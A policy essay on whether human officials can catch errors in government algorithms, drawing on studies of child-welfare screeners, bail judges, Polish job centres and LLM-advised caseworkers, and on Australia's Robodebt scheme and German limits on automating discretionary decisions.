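Reaching an official helps a person only if the official notices that the computer's result is bad and is willing to depart from it. Researchers have mostly studied this by looking at what people do when a computer's advice is wrong, and they have found two opposite tendencies. People with automation bias accept the computer's output even when other information shows that it is wrong, while people with algorithm aversion reject its advice even when it is right, often because they have seen it make mistakes. Neither kind of official is much use to someone like Bram, who needs one who will reject the program's count of his joint account but still trust the thousands of counts that are correct.

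### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, analysed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and related documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made solely by computer, as EU data protection law does. An agency can get around this by having someone approve every result without really looking at it. Another fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to override the computer. The remaining seven require "meaningful" oversight. They don't define it precisely, but suggest that the overseer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

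Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores, but typically to detain people they would have released had they followed the scores. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green also argues that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

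His other objection is that oversight policies make faulty systems look acceptable. The Austrian employment service described its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when the public grew concerned. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The person closest to the decision takes the blame, and those who chose the system can point to the safeguard. A government could use a hardship clause in the same way. If critics complained that the asset limit for rent benefit was badly set, the minister could reply that the law allows exceptions, whether or not anyone had received one.

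Green would therefore make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. The agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and is trustworthy, and that people can oversee it as the agency proposes. It would run experiments to test how well people oversee the algorithm, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring this afterwards. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. A benefits agency that relied on its staff to catch errors like Bram's could hide 50 faulty files among 1,000 test files, then count how many faults the staff corrected and how many correct results they wrongly changed.

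Such a test would cover only the faults that someone had thought to plant. It would still be much better than assuming that officials will notice, and the agency is much better placed to run it than the people who might be harmed. Green's claim that people oversee algorithms badly is more open to dispute. Much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as risk scores and face matches, and he acknowledges one evaluation in which officials overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

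### Child-welfare screeners with miscalculated scores

That evaluation comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a program calculated from administrative records. The program marked a report for mandatory investigation if it predicted a high enough risk of the authorities later removing a child from the home. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to close such a report.

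The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. Deliberately showing them wrong scores in cases involving real children would have been unethical. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using 11,802 reports from before and after the program's introduction.

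The workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the others. The home visits suggest that they chose well, since the county opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they investigated in this range, compared with 15% of the other families they investigated.

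The workers did less well when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the program marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake. They therefore spared 43% of the wrongly marked families, but they closed 34% of marked reports overall, so they would have spared many of these families anyway. The difference of nine percentage points better measures how far they recognised the mistake. This result is the more relevant one for benefit claimants, because a tenant with a wrongful repayment demand, like a family under needless investigation, needs an official to lift a burden the computer has imposed.

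The study is limited because most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct, and because the researchers could not vary the working conditions to find out what helped. But the trained staff in it were making real decisions, and they did not follow the program blindly.

### Judges who overrode the algorithm

Bail judges also often override algorithms, with much worse results. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large city on the American east coast where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of those to detain high-risk ones, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary,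 *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

A judge who often overrides the algorithm may want to release more people, so a high override rate does not show that the judge is bad at predicting. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 80 with the lowest scores.

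Nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants who had come before more lenient judges.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The 10% who beat the algorithm resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

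The better and weaker judges used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way, but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

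Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy is right for every official. A hardship clause fits poorly with this conclusion because it usually gives everyone in the office the same power. An agency could assign difficult cases to the officials who handle them best, but it would first have to identify those officials.

### Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019 every Polish job centre had to sort unemployed people into profiles by computer, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the values built into the system. Critics had complained that the earlier arrangements were opaque and left too much to officials' discretion. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the program scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as the person's age and time out of work, came from existing records, and a counsellor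 chose the other 16 from fixed lists. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. The resulting profile determined what help the person could apply for.

Staff could change a profile, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that they did so in just under one case in 100. AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, reports that most staff lacked the time to consider the profiles in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned their choice. The software recorded every change and prompted clerks to type a justification, but they did not have to explain why they accepted a profile.

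A low override rate alone does not prove that officials were too passive, because if nearly all the profiles were right, there was little to correct. The clerks may also have used their judgment earlier, by choosing answers that led to a different profile when they thought someone deserved more help, just as Dutch officials entered the town hall's address for homeless people. But the reasons the clerks themselves gave suggest pressure more than satisfaction with the results.

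The gap between Poland and Allegheny County matters a great deal when a fault harms many people. In the earlier example, 12,000 of the 100,000 people harmed by a bad rule reached an official. Officials would help about 120 of those 12,000 if they departed from the result at the Polish rate, and 5,160 if they did so as often as the Allegheny County screeners closed wrongly marked reports.

### Experiments with AI assistants

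Most of these results predate language-model chatbots, which can answer an official's questions about the rules in ordinary sentences. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how such advice affects 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food assistance but do not decide the applications. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a suggested answer beside each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance to control their accuracy, which ranged from 53% to 100%.

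Without suggestions, the caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly. Suggestions from the best simulated chatbots, which were at least 96% accurate, raised this by 27 percentage points, and even the worst chatbots raised it by 8 points. But on easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut the share of correct answers by two thirds.

An agency that looked only at average accuracy would introduce the chatbot, and that would be the right choice for most clients. But a chatbot that misreads a rule can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. The caseworkers were least able to protect clients from such mistakes on questions they could have answered themselves.

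They also rejected a lot of good advice. On the hardest questions, they answered 65% correctly when every suggestion was right, though copying the suggestions would have given them 100%. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling-off an "AI underreliance plateau" and suggest that people may not have trusted the advice and may have been unable to judge its quality. The same people could therefore follow a chatbot too much on easy questions and too little on hard ones.

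*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, and the cadets were no more likely than the public to accept correct advice.

How the computer presents its advice also affects people's accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested an AI assistant that helped people check facts in cases where the AI was not very confident. When people saw only the evidence the assistant had found, without its verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% in cases the AI had judged correctly. In cases it had judged wrongly, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help. This was the only form of help tested that improved accuracy when the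 AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong.

A benefits agency could apply this by showing an official Bram's bank record before showing the rejection. The official might then notice the sister's name on the account. This would work less well if a language model chose which documents to show. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study conducted with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could trace themes through a family's file. But the models could not correctly identify which case notes were relevant to the goals set for the family, especially in complex cases, where exceptions are most likely to be needed.

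Laboratory results may also change once staff use a tool every day. The Los Angeles project included a 14-week trial of a real chatbot, and Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use tended to decline. Caseworkers who stop using the chatbot can no longer be misled by its mistakes, but they also lose its help.

### Why the results differ

The studies measure different things, so nobody can rank the groups by a single score. But the groups' circumstances suggest why some people catch errors and others do not.

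| Study | Who could depart from the advice | What they did | What they knew beyond the advice | What made departing costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Child-welfare screeners | Closed 43% of reports wrongly marked as mandatory | The telephone call and the underlying records | A supervisor had to approve |
| Angelova and colleagues | Bail judges | Overrode often, but 90% did worse than the algorithm | Details such as mental health and finances | Possible blame if a released defendant offended |
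| AlgorithmWatch | Polish job centre clerks | Changed just under 1% of profiles | The conversation with the job seeker | A written reason and fear of supervisors |
| Gosciak and colleagues | Nonprofit caseworkers | Lost two thirds of their correct answers on easy questions after wrong advice | Only their own knowledge of the rules | Nothing, since it was a test |

Independent information seems to have helped the screeners most. When the program wrongly counted a family's history as zero, the screeners could still find the correct history in the database, and they had heard the caller. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who started later would do as well, which matters more as experienced staff retire. The judges' results show that extra information is not enough if officials give weight to the wrong parts of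 it.

Officials also need time to look at this information. The screeners had time, but the Polish clerks mostly did not. Faulty systems can also use up officials' time. In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, based on two years of fieldwork at an American agency, Saxena and Guha (2023) found that caseworkers had to do extra "repair work", without extra resources, when algorithms disrupted their decisions and procedures. One simple tool led to better outcomes for families, but only after the agency had invested heavily in the conditions for using it properly. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) studied four algorithms at a child-welfare agency for eight months and similarly concluded that algorithms can support officials' discretion if the agency's procedures fully support the algorithms.

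People learn to distrust a system when they repeatedly see it make the same mistake, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. But officials often see only one kind of mistake. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but a judge who detains a harmless person never finds out. Similarly, an auditor may find a benefit payment that the law did not allow, but if a tenant is wrongly refused and does not object, benefit officials see no sign of an error. Telling officials which refusals a court later reversed would give them some of the missing information.

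The effect of having to justify an override is harder to assess. In Poland, this duty made agreeing with the computer easier and safer than disagreeing. But the screeners needed a supervisor's approval only when they wanted to close a marked report, and they still closed a third of them. This may be because approval let screeners share responsibility with a supervisor, whereas Polish clerks had to justify their decision to one. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

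Research on bail supports the idea that sharing responsibility affects officials' decisions. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. The results are consistent with judges feeling less exposed to blame when they can point to the algorithm. A benefits agency could use the same effect to help claimants. If the program flagged Anna's balance as €50 over the limit and suggested considering an exception, the official would not have to be the first to propose one.

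More pressure on officials does not necessarily help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. After the election they returned to their earlier habits, and defendants' rate of misconduct hardly changed. Voters can blame a judge for a crime committed by someone on release, so the judges seem to have protected themselves by agreeing with the algorithm.

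An agency could reduce this imbalance by asking officials for a short reason whether they accept or reject the computer's result. If it asked for one in every case, officials would soon fall back on standard phrases, but it could limit the duty to cases with a warning sign, such as a very large repayment or a claimant who disputes the data.

### Granting an exception to a correct result

Almost all of this evidence is about wrong results like Bram's, rather than results like Anna's, which are correct but unfair. An official with no automation bias would check Anna's bank balance, confirm that it was €30,050, and refuse her the benefit. To help her, the official has to accept that the calculation is correct and then decide that the result is unfair enough to justify an exception.

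The experiments cannot show how often officials do this. They also count it as a mistake, because the researchers decide beforehand which answer is correct and treat any departure from it as an error. *What is Human in Judgment?* counts the rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion, so an official who gave Anna the benefit would appear to distrust computers for no reason. The bail study has a similar limit. At the bail stage, the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who releases a sick defendant out of compassion scores worse if the defendant then misses a court date. A legislature that adopts a hardship clause may want officials to act on that compassion.

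Granting an exception is in one respect easier than finding an error, because the official does not have to discover a hidden fault. Anna can tell the official about the funeral. But the official also needs the legal power to grant an exception and the confidence to use it, and training in how the program works does not provide either. The Dutch officials who handled students' requests about their parents' income had both. Under the strict reading of "urgent reasons", the wording allowed exceptions, but officials had little encouragement to make them.

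The computer can influence an official's decision about an exception even when it makes no error. In experiments that Green describes, judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, after seeing a risk score, without realising it. An official whose screen shows a balance, a limit and a red warning may similarly concentrate on the €50 and give little thought to why Anna had it. If the screen first displayed a question about whether anything unusual had happened, the official would at least begin with her circumstances.

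Green would let a trustworthy algorithm make most decisions that need little discretion and keep people in charge of those that need a lot. This scheme does not quite fit rent benefit, which needs little discretion for nearly every tenant but does need it in Anna's case. An agency could apply his test separately to each question, leaving the calculation to the program and having an official judge whether the result is unfair. It would then need evidence that officials can judge unfairness well, which the experiments on wrong advice do not provide.

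### Bias and uneven treatment

The main objection to giving officials more freedom is that they will use it unequally. The old Dutch grants office paid girls less than boys, and computers do not prevent such discrimination if officials can choose when to follow them. In an earlier version of the bail study, Albright (2023) found that judges differed in how often they followed lenient recommendations. As a result, the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

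People may also follow a computer's advice selectively. In experiments in the Netherlands, participants more readily followed a prediction that a teacher would perform badly if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This happened whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert, and participants showed no general automation bias. An official who behaves this way might look for an exception when the computer rejects an applicant they sympathise with, but accept the same result for someone they already distrust.

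Allowing officials to depart from the standard rule only in a person's favour would stop them from cutting a grant because a student owned a car, but it would not be enough. Albright's result concerns lenient decisions, and officials who are more generous to some people than to others can widen a gap without leaving anyone worse off than under the standard rule.

Automated results can be biased too, and overrides sometimes reduce the bias. Saxena and Guha cite research by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues on the Allegheny County program, which found that its recommendations were racially biased and that screeners reduced the disparity by overriding erroneous ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the program neither significantly reduced nor increased racial disparities, and they saw no sign that screeners followed it less often for families in richer neighbourhoods. The 10%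 of bail judges who outperformed the algorithm were fairer as well as more accurate.

So discretion does not always make treatment less equal, but an agency cannot assume that its officials will act more like the screeners than the judges. Green recommends recording overrides and checking them for racial disparities. An agency with a hardship clause would also have to record refusals, because a list of exceptions leaves out people who asked and were refused. It could then compare decisions about applicants in similar circumstances and have two officials each decide some of the same cases without knowing the other's decision. If they often disagreed about cases like Anna's, the agency would need clearer guidance on what counts as unfair, even if neither official was prejudiced.

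## Robodebt and the limits of case-by-case correction

When an official makes an exception for one person, others with the same problem benefit only if someone also corrects the rule, the data or the program. That correction is the fifth condition. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a hard test of this condition because many people who complained won on legal grounds, without having to ask for leniency. A tribunal questioned the legal basis of the scheme's calculations in 431 decisions, but none of those decisions stopped the scheme.

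### How averaging created debts

Australians who work part-time or casually while on benefits often have to report their earnings each fortnight, because earnings can reduce the payment. The tax office holds annual income figures from employers. Before Robodebt, officials compared the two, and compliance officers reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They often asked the recipient and the employer for more information, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024), a speech by Justice Kyrou to the Australian Academy of Law.

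From 2015 a program did most of this work. It divided a person's wages for the tax year equally among the 26 fortnights and compared each share with what the person had reported, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains. If the share was higher, the department invited the person to disprove it. The department demanded repayment from anyone who did not reply or whose explanation it rejected. It also presumed the recipient was at fault and added a 10% "recovery fee".

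Suppose Emma earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in total, and then loses her job. From January to June, the second half of the Australian tax year, she receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight and truthfully reports no earnings. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight | July to December | January to June |
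|---|---|---|
| What Emma earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Her income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | Not applicable | A$150 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | A$450 |

The alleged overpayment comes to A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, and the fee raises the total to A$6,435. Emma owes none of this, but the calculation shows a debt because it counts half her wages in months when she had no job.

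Averaging a year's income gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. But people often claim a benefit because their income has dropped, so the method was most accurate for the people least likely to need one. Emma could disprove the debt with payslips if she still had them. The scheme covered debts going back to the tax year 2010–11, so a letter in 2016 could ask about wages from five years earlier. Under Robodebt, failing to answer a letter was enough to create a debt, but many people do not act on official letters. When the Dutch benefits agency wrote to people who might be missing out on the healthcare benefit, about 65% did not apply.

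Because officers no longer had to investigate each discrepancy, the government could pursue far more people. The original proposal projected 866,857 checks and savings of about A$1 billion. A royal commission, quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, later called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. Federal judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from roughly 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019 (Jenkins, 2021, *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*). The government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, and several people took their own lives while it was pursuing them for false debts (The New Daily, 2023, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*).

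### Legal warnings that did not stop the scheme

Human Services ran Robodebt, and Social Services was responsible for the policy. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at Social Services advised that the law required using the income a person actually received in each fortnight, not an average. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

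Recipients could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. At its first tier, the tribunal heard social security cases in private, usually with only the applicant present, and did not publish its decisions. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022 it questioned the legal basis of averaging in 431 of these decisions and accepted the method in about 114.

In March 2017 a member of the tribunal, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging income could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. He had invited the government to the hearing and sent it questions, but it did not attend, and its written reply left two of the questions unanswered. Government lawyers found no grounds to challenge his decision, but the government did not tell the tribunal about it in later cases.

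The government could have appealed against such rulings to the tribunal's second tier, which usually publishes its decisions, but it never did. In May 2018 government lawyers recommended against one appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the royal commission found that Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning" of the rulings against it. The department justified this by pointing out that not every tribunal member had rejected averaging.

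The head of the department's appeals branch told the royal commission that its 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, although the staff had other work too. But one member of staff who noted the reason for each defeat would soon have seen the same reason recurring, without anyone needing to read every decision. The head of the department had a legal duty to take relevant rulings into account, but could not do so because nobody reported these rulings.

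An outside investigation did not stop the scheme either. In January 2017, after public criticism, Human Services paused it and the Ombudsman began to investigate. In April, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with law and policy, a month after Carney had reached the opposite conclusion in an unpublished decision. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during this investigation. Human Services restarted the scheme and continued it until after September 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the law.

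### Why a waiver is the wrong remedy

If Emma had not known about the tribunal, she might have asked the government to waive her debt. She would have had to point to "special circumstances" in her own life, such as an illness, even though the debt came from a calculation that the department was applying to hundreds of thousands of people. She might first have had to defend her honesty, because a knowingly false statement rules out a waiver and the department already presumed she was at fault.

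If she succeeded, an official would waive a debt she had never owed. Her file would still record an overpayment of A$5,850 and wages she had apparently failed to report. The department could count the waiver as generosity, although it had no right to the money. The program would send the same letter to the next person who had worked for half a year. A waiver is suited to cases where someone really was overpaid and repayment would be unfair.

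A waiver could still have helped Emma if debt collectors were calling her, because it might have come much sooner than a court ruling. But an official should check that a debt exists before deciding whether to forgive it. If the law required this, officials would check the calculation every time someone requested a waiver, and an official who looked at Emma's payslips would have found that she owed nothing.

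Murphy approved the first Robodebt settlement in June 2021. The government consented to court declarations that some of its decisions had not been validly made and agreed not to recover invalid debts from certain group members, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Unlike a waiver, such a declaration establishes that the person never owed the money.

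### How helping individuals can hide a fault

Waivers also cause an agency to lose its best-informed critics, as do other individual remedies, including some that are legally correct. The people who challenge a decision are often those with the most time, confidence or help from an adviser, and once they get their money back, they have little reason to continue. A higher court then never hears the case, and the agency can easily assume that people who have not complained have nothing to complain about.

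Conceding individual cases can also cost an agency very little. The government claimed an average of about A$4,070 from each person. If the 431 debts that the tribunal questioned were of average size, losing all of them cost about A$1.8 million, or 0.1% of the A$1.763 billion total. An agency that cared only about the money would accept those losses to avoid an appeal that could end the whole scheme. The advice of May 2018 followed this reasoning. The tribunal's decisions were also rulings on the law, so they were a much clearer warning to the government than a waiver granted because someone was ill.

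The Dutch childcare benefit affair suggests that individual relief can hide a fault even when the people providing it mean well. The Council of State decided about 100 childcare benefit cases a year, while 630,000 parents received the benefit. Van Ettekoven writes that the court saw only a small part of the problem. He adds that no parent in the cases it saw was entirely free of blame, so the judges may have had an unrepresentative picture of the families in financial trouble.

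From 2015 or 2016 the judges also arranged settlements at hearings, such as affordable payment plans. The agency often withdrew the disputed decision, and the parent then withdrew the appeal. This helped the parent but left no ruling for another parent's lawyer to cite. Even the case law analysis commissioned by the parliamentary committee omitted the settlements, because its author could not find them in the database. Legal scholars had little material to work with and paid little attention. Only two wrote about the all-or-nothing rulings while the court was making them.

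Van Ettekoven says the court realised only gradually what its rulings meant for parents who had never appealed. He credits two 2017 reports, by the National Ombudsman and a government advisory council, with making the effects clear. With hindsight, he thinks the court should have forced the agency to make proportionate decisions earlier. Given the number of decisions the agency made each year, this would have achieved more than all the settlements and minor corrections together.

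A parent who could not pay the rent had no duty to stay in debt for the sake of other parents, so judges were not wrong to settle cases, even if refusing would have increased the pressure for reform. Helping one person can also reveal a wider fault. After one citizen reported a wrong rent figure, the Dutch benefits agency corrected thousands of others. The settlements and tribunal rulings did harm only because nobody used them to find and correct similar cases.

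### Exceptions as warning signals

Supporters of hardship clauses can therefore reply that exceptions help reveal faults. If officials keep departing from the same rule for the same reason, the rule is probably faulty. Robodebt lends this some support, because the tribunal had identified the fault years before the government stopped using the method. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes Murphy's view that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or, if it disagreed, by appealing to a court. Van Ettekoven similarly wants parliament, government and the courts to set up a feedback system so that they share signs of a possible system failure in time.

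An agency would first need a log of exceptions, in which officials would record the rule, the data source and the reason for departing from the result. The reason would have to be specific, such as "annual income spread over months without work", which points to averaging, rather than "special circumstances". The log would also have to include refused requests, settlements and debts dropped before a hearing, since an agency could otherwise keep its worst cases out of the figures by conceding them early. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended part of this. It called for Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, to identify tribunal rulings that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials, and to give frontline staff better ways to report problems.

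The agency would then need a threshold at which it must investigate, and the result depends heavily on whether it counts errors as a share of all demands or only of those reviewed. Suppose it sends 10,000 repayment demands a month, 100 people ask for a review, and officials cancel 50 of the debts because the income figure was wrong. That is 0.5% of all demands, which sounds like good performance, but half of those reviewed. Robodebt had the same gap on a larger scale. The tribunal made about one ruling against income averaging for every thousand people affected, but most of its rulings on the method were against it.

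The higher percentage can also mislead, because people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review. The agency could estimate the error rate among unchallenged demands by checking a random sample of 200 by hand. If 60 were wrong, about 3,000 of each month's demands would probably be wrong. The sample would include people who never open their letters and therefore don't appear in a log of exceptions.

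A legal error needs a different trigger. Once a tribunal member holds that a method is unlawful, the agency should have to appeal or stop using it, without waiting for another 430 rulings. Under that rule, Carney's decision would have forced the agency to do one or the other in March 2017, more than two years before the government stopped averaging.

Someone also needs the power to pause the system while the fault is investigated. Human Services had that power and used it in January 2017, but it spent the pause improving the online process and then resumed averaging. A pause is therefore of limited use if the people investigating the fault are also responsible for the expected savings. The royal commission recommended that the government consider setting up a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The recommendation covers technical aspects and fairness, but not a power to stop a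 system. That power should apply to the harmful step, such as sending demands or suspending payments, because switching off a whole benefits system would leave millions of people without money.

### What Australia changed and what could still go wrong

Parliament replaced the old tribunal through the Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024. Kyrou, writing before the bill passed, explains that the new tribunal must publish decisions that its president thinks involve a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for policy or administration. The president must also inform ministers and agencies of systemic problems that emerge from the cases, and the annual report to parliament must summarise what the tribunal did about them. The president can refer an important case to a senior panel, whose rulings other members must generally take into account. The tribunal can also compel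 an agency to attend a hearing. Kyrou believes these rules would have led the tribunal to confront Robodebt by March 2017.

Kyrou's confidence seems reasonable for a case like Robodebt, in which hundreds of people appealed and most won. The system depends much more on luck when hardly anyone appeals. He also concedes that the government might have avoided a ruling by the senior panel. If an agency drops a debt before the panel can decide the case, it again helps one person but keeps using the same method.

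Carney, the professor who ruled against averaging in 2017, is more doubtful. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that the reforms protect individuals better and show promise against systemic harm, though this is untested, but do little about the deeper structural reasons why governments take such risks. The history of the Administrative Review Council supports his view. The council was responsible for monitoring the whole system of administrative law, and the royal commission thought it could have investigated the tribunal's Robodebt rulings. The government ended its funding in the 2015–16 budget, which also contained Robodebt, and the council ceased to exist even though the law establishing it remained in force. Parliament has since re-established the council, which has published a *Social Security Issues Paper* on how people challenge decisions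 about benefits.

Counting exceptions can also discourage officials from making them. If 50 exceptions trigger an investigation, a manager may try to prevent it by telling staff to be strict after the 45th. Random checks and tribunal rulings are harder to manipulate, because the manager does not choose which cases they cover. The Ombudsman was misled in 2017, which is a reason to give investigators direct access to the log and the legal advice, so that they do not depend on officials' summaries.

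Even with a well-kept log, the government only learns that something is wrong. Someone with authority over the statute or the program still has to correct it, unless the law gives a minister the power to grant hardship relief to whole groups.

### Correcting the results of people who never complained

Once an agency has found the fault, it has to decide what to do about past cases. The Australian government eventually announced that it would cancel every demand that relied wholly or partly on averaging and repay the money it had collected from them. Emma would have benefited without knowing about the tribunal or proving anything about her life. Some refunds may also go to people who were overpaid, but that is probably acceptable when the agency caused the problem and checking hundreds of thousands of old files would take years.

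The Commonwealth Ombudsman made a similar case in August 2025, after investigating unlawful benefit cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework. The Ombudsman recommended that the two responsible agencies have a plan for finding errors and measuring their scale, which could include "large-scale remediation (not only case-by-case)". Large-scale remediation would be simpler and faster for both the agencies and the people affected. For instance, an agency could pay everyone who lost money through the same fault and investigate only cases where its own records gave reason for doubt.

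Compensation for the harm Robodebt caused has depended more on people coming forward. The 2021 settlement provided A$112 million on top of the refunds and cancelled debts. The royal commission then uncovered new evidence about what ministers and officials had known, and the group's lawyers appealed against the settlement in September 2024. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029*, approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026. The government will pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the settlement scheme.

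Services Australia sent notices to eligible people by post, email, text message or online inbox in November 2025. They had to register by 6 March 2026, or by 15 May if they applied late. Those who did not register, because they missed the notice or no longer trusted the welfare agency's letters, get no compensation. About 125,000 registered claimants will share the money, according to SBS. Divided equally, it would be A$3,800 each. The claimants number less than a third of the 433,000 people in Murphy's figures, although not all of those people were necessarily eligible.

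Claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment of their losses. The lawyers expect to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Those who choose an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028.

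## Whether a decision with room for exceptions may be automated

The Dutch benefits agency issues far too many decisions for officials to make each one, even under an act that contains a hardship clause. But applying a hardship clause requires judgment, and several countries allow full automation only for decisions that require none. On a strict reading of such a rule, adding a hardship clause to a benefit law would oblige the agency to have a human decide every claim, including those from people with nothing unusual to report.

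Whether a computer can still decide the ordinary cases depends partly on the kind of power involved. A hardship clause leaves a large group of cases that need no judgment, whereas the Australian power to cancel a job seeker's payment requires someone to make a choice every time.

### Germany's restriction on automated discretion

Since January 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to issue decisions without human involvement if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion ("Ermessen") nor a margin of assessment ("Beurteilungsspielraum") (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). A margin of assessment is an authority's freedom to judge whether a loosely worded condition applies. Ludwigs and Velling (2023), in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, trace the second condition to a parliamentary committee,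 which reasoned that exercising discretion and assessing an individual situation both require an act of human will.

Section 35a allows full automation only where a legal provision permits it, which leaves the choice to lawmakers. Developers have to build every change in the law into a running program, which can take a long time, and only lawmakers may accept that delay. In the Australian benefit cancellations, the delay lasted 27 months. German lawmakers have permitted full automation for registering cars online and for collecting the broadcasting fee. The fee provision, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, excludes discretionary decisions, as section 35a does.

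A more specific statute can set the restriction aside, so Ludwigs and Velling describe it as a warning to lawmakers. Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 does not exclude discretionary decisions from automation, but it requires authorities to check regularly that their systems are suitable, objective and economical.

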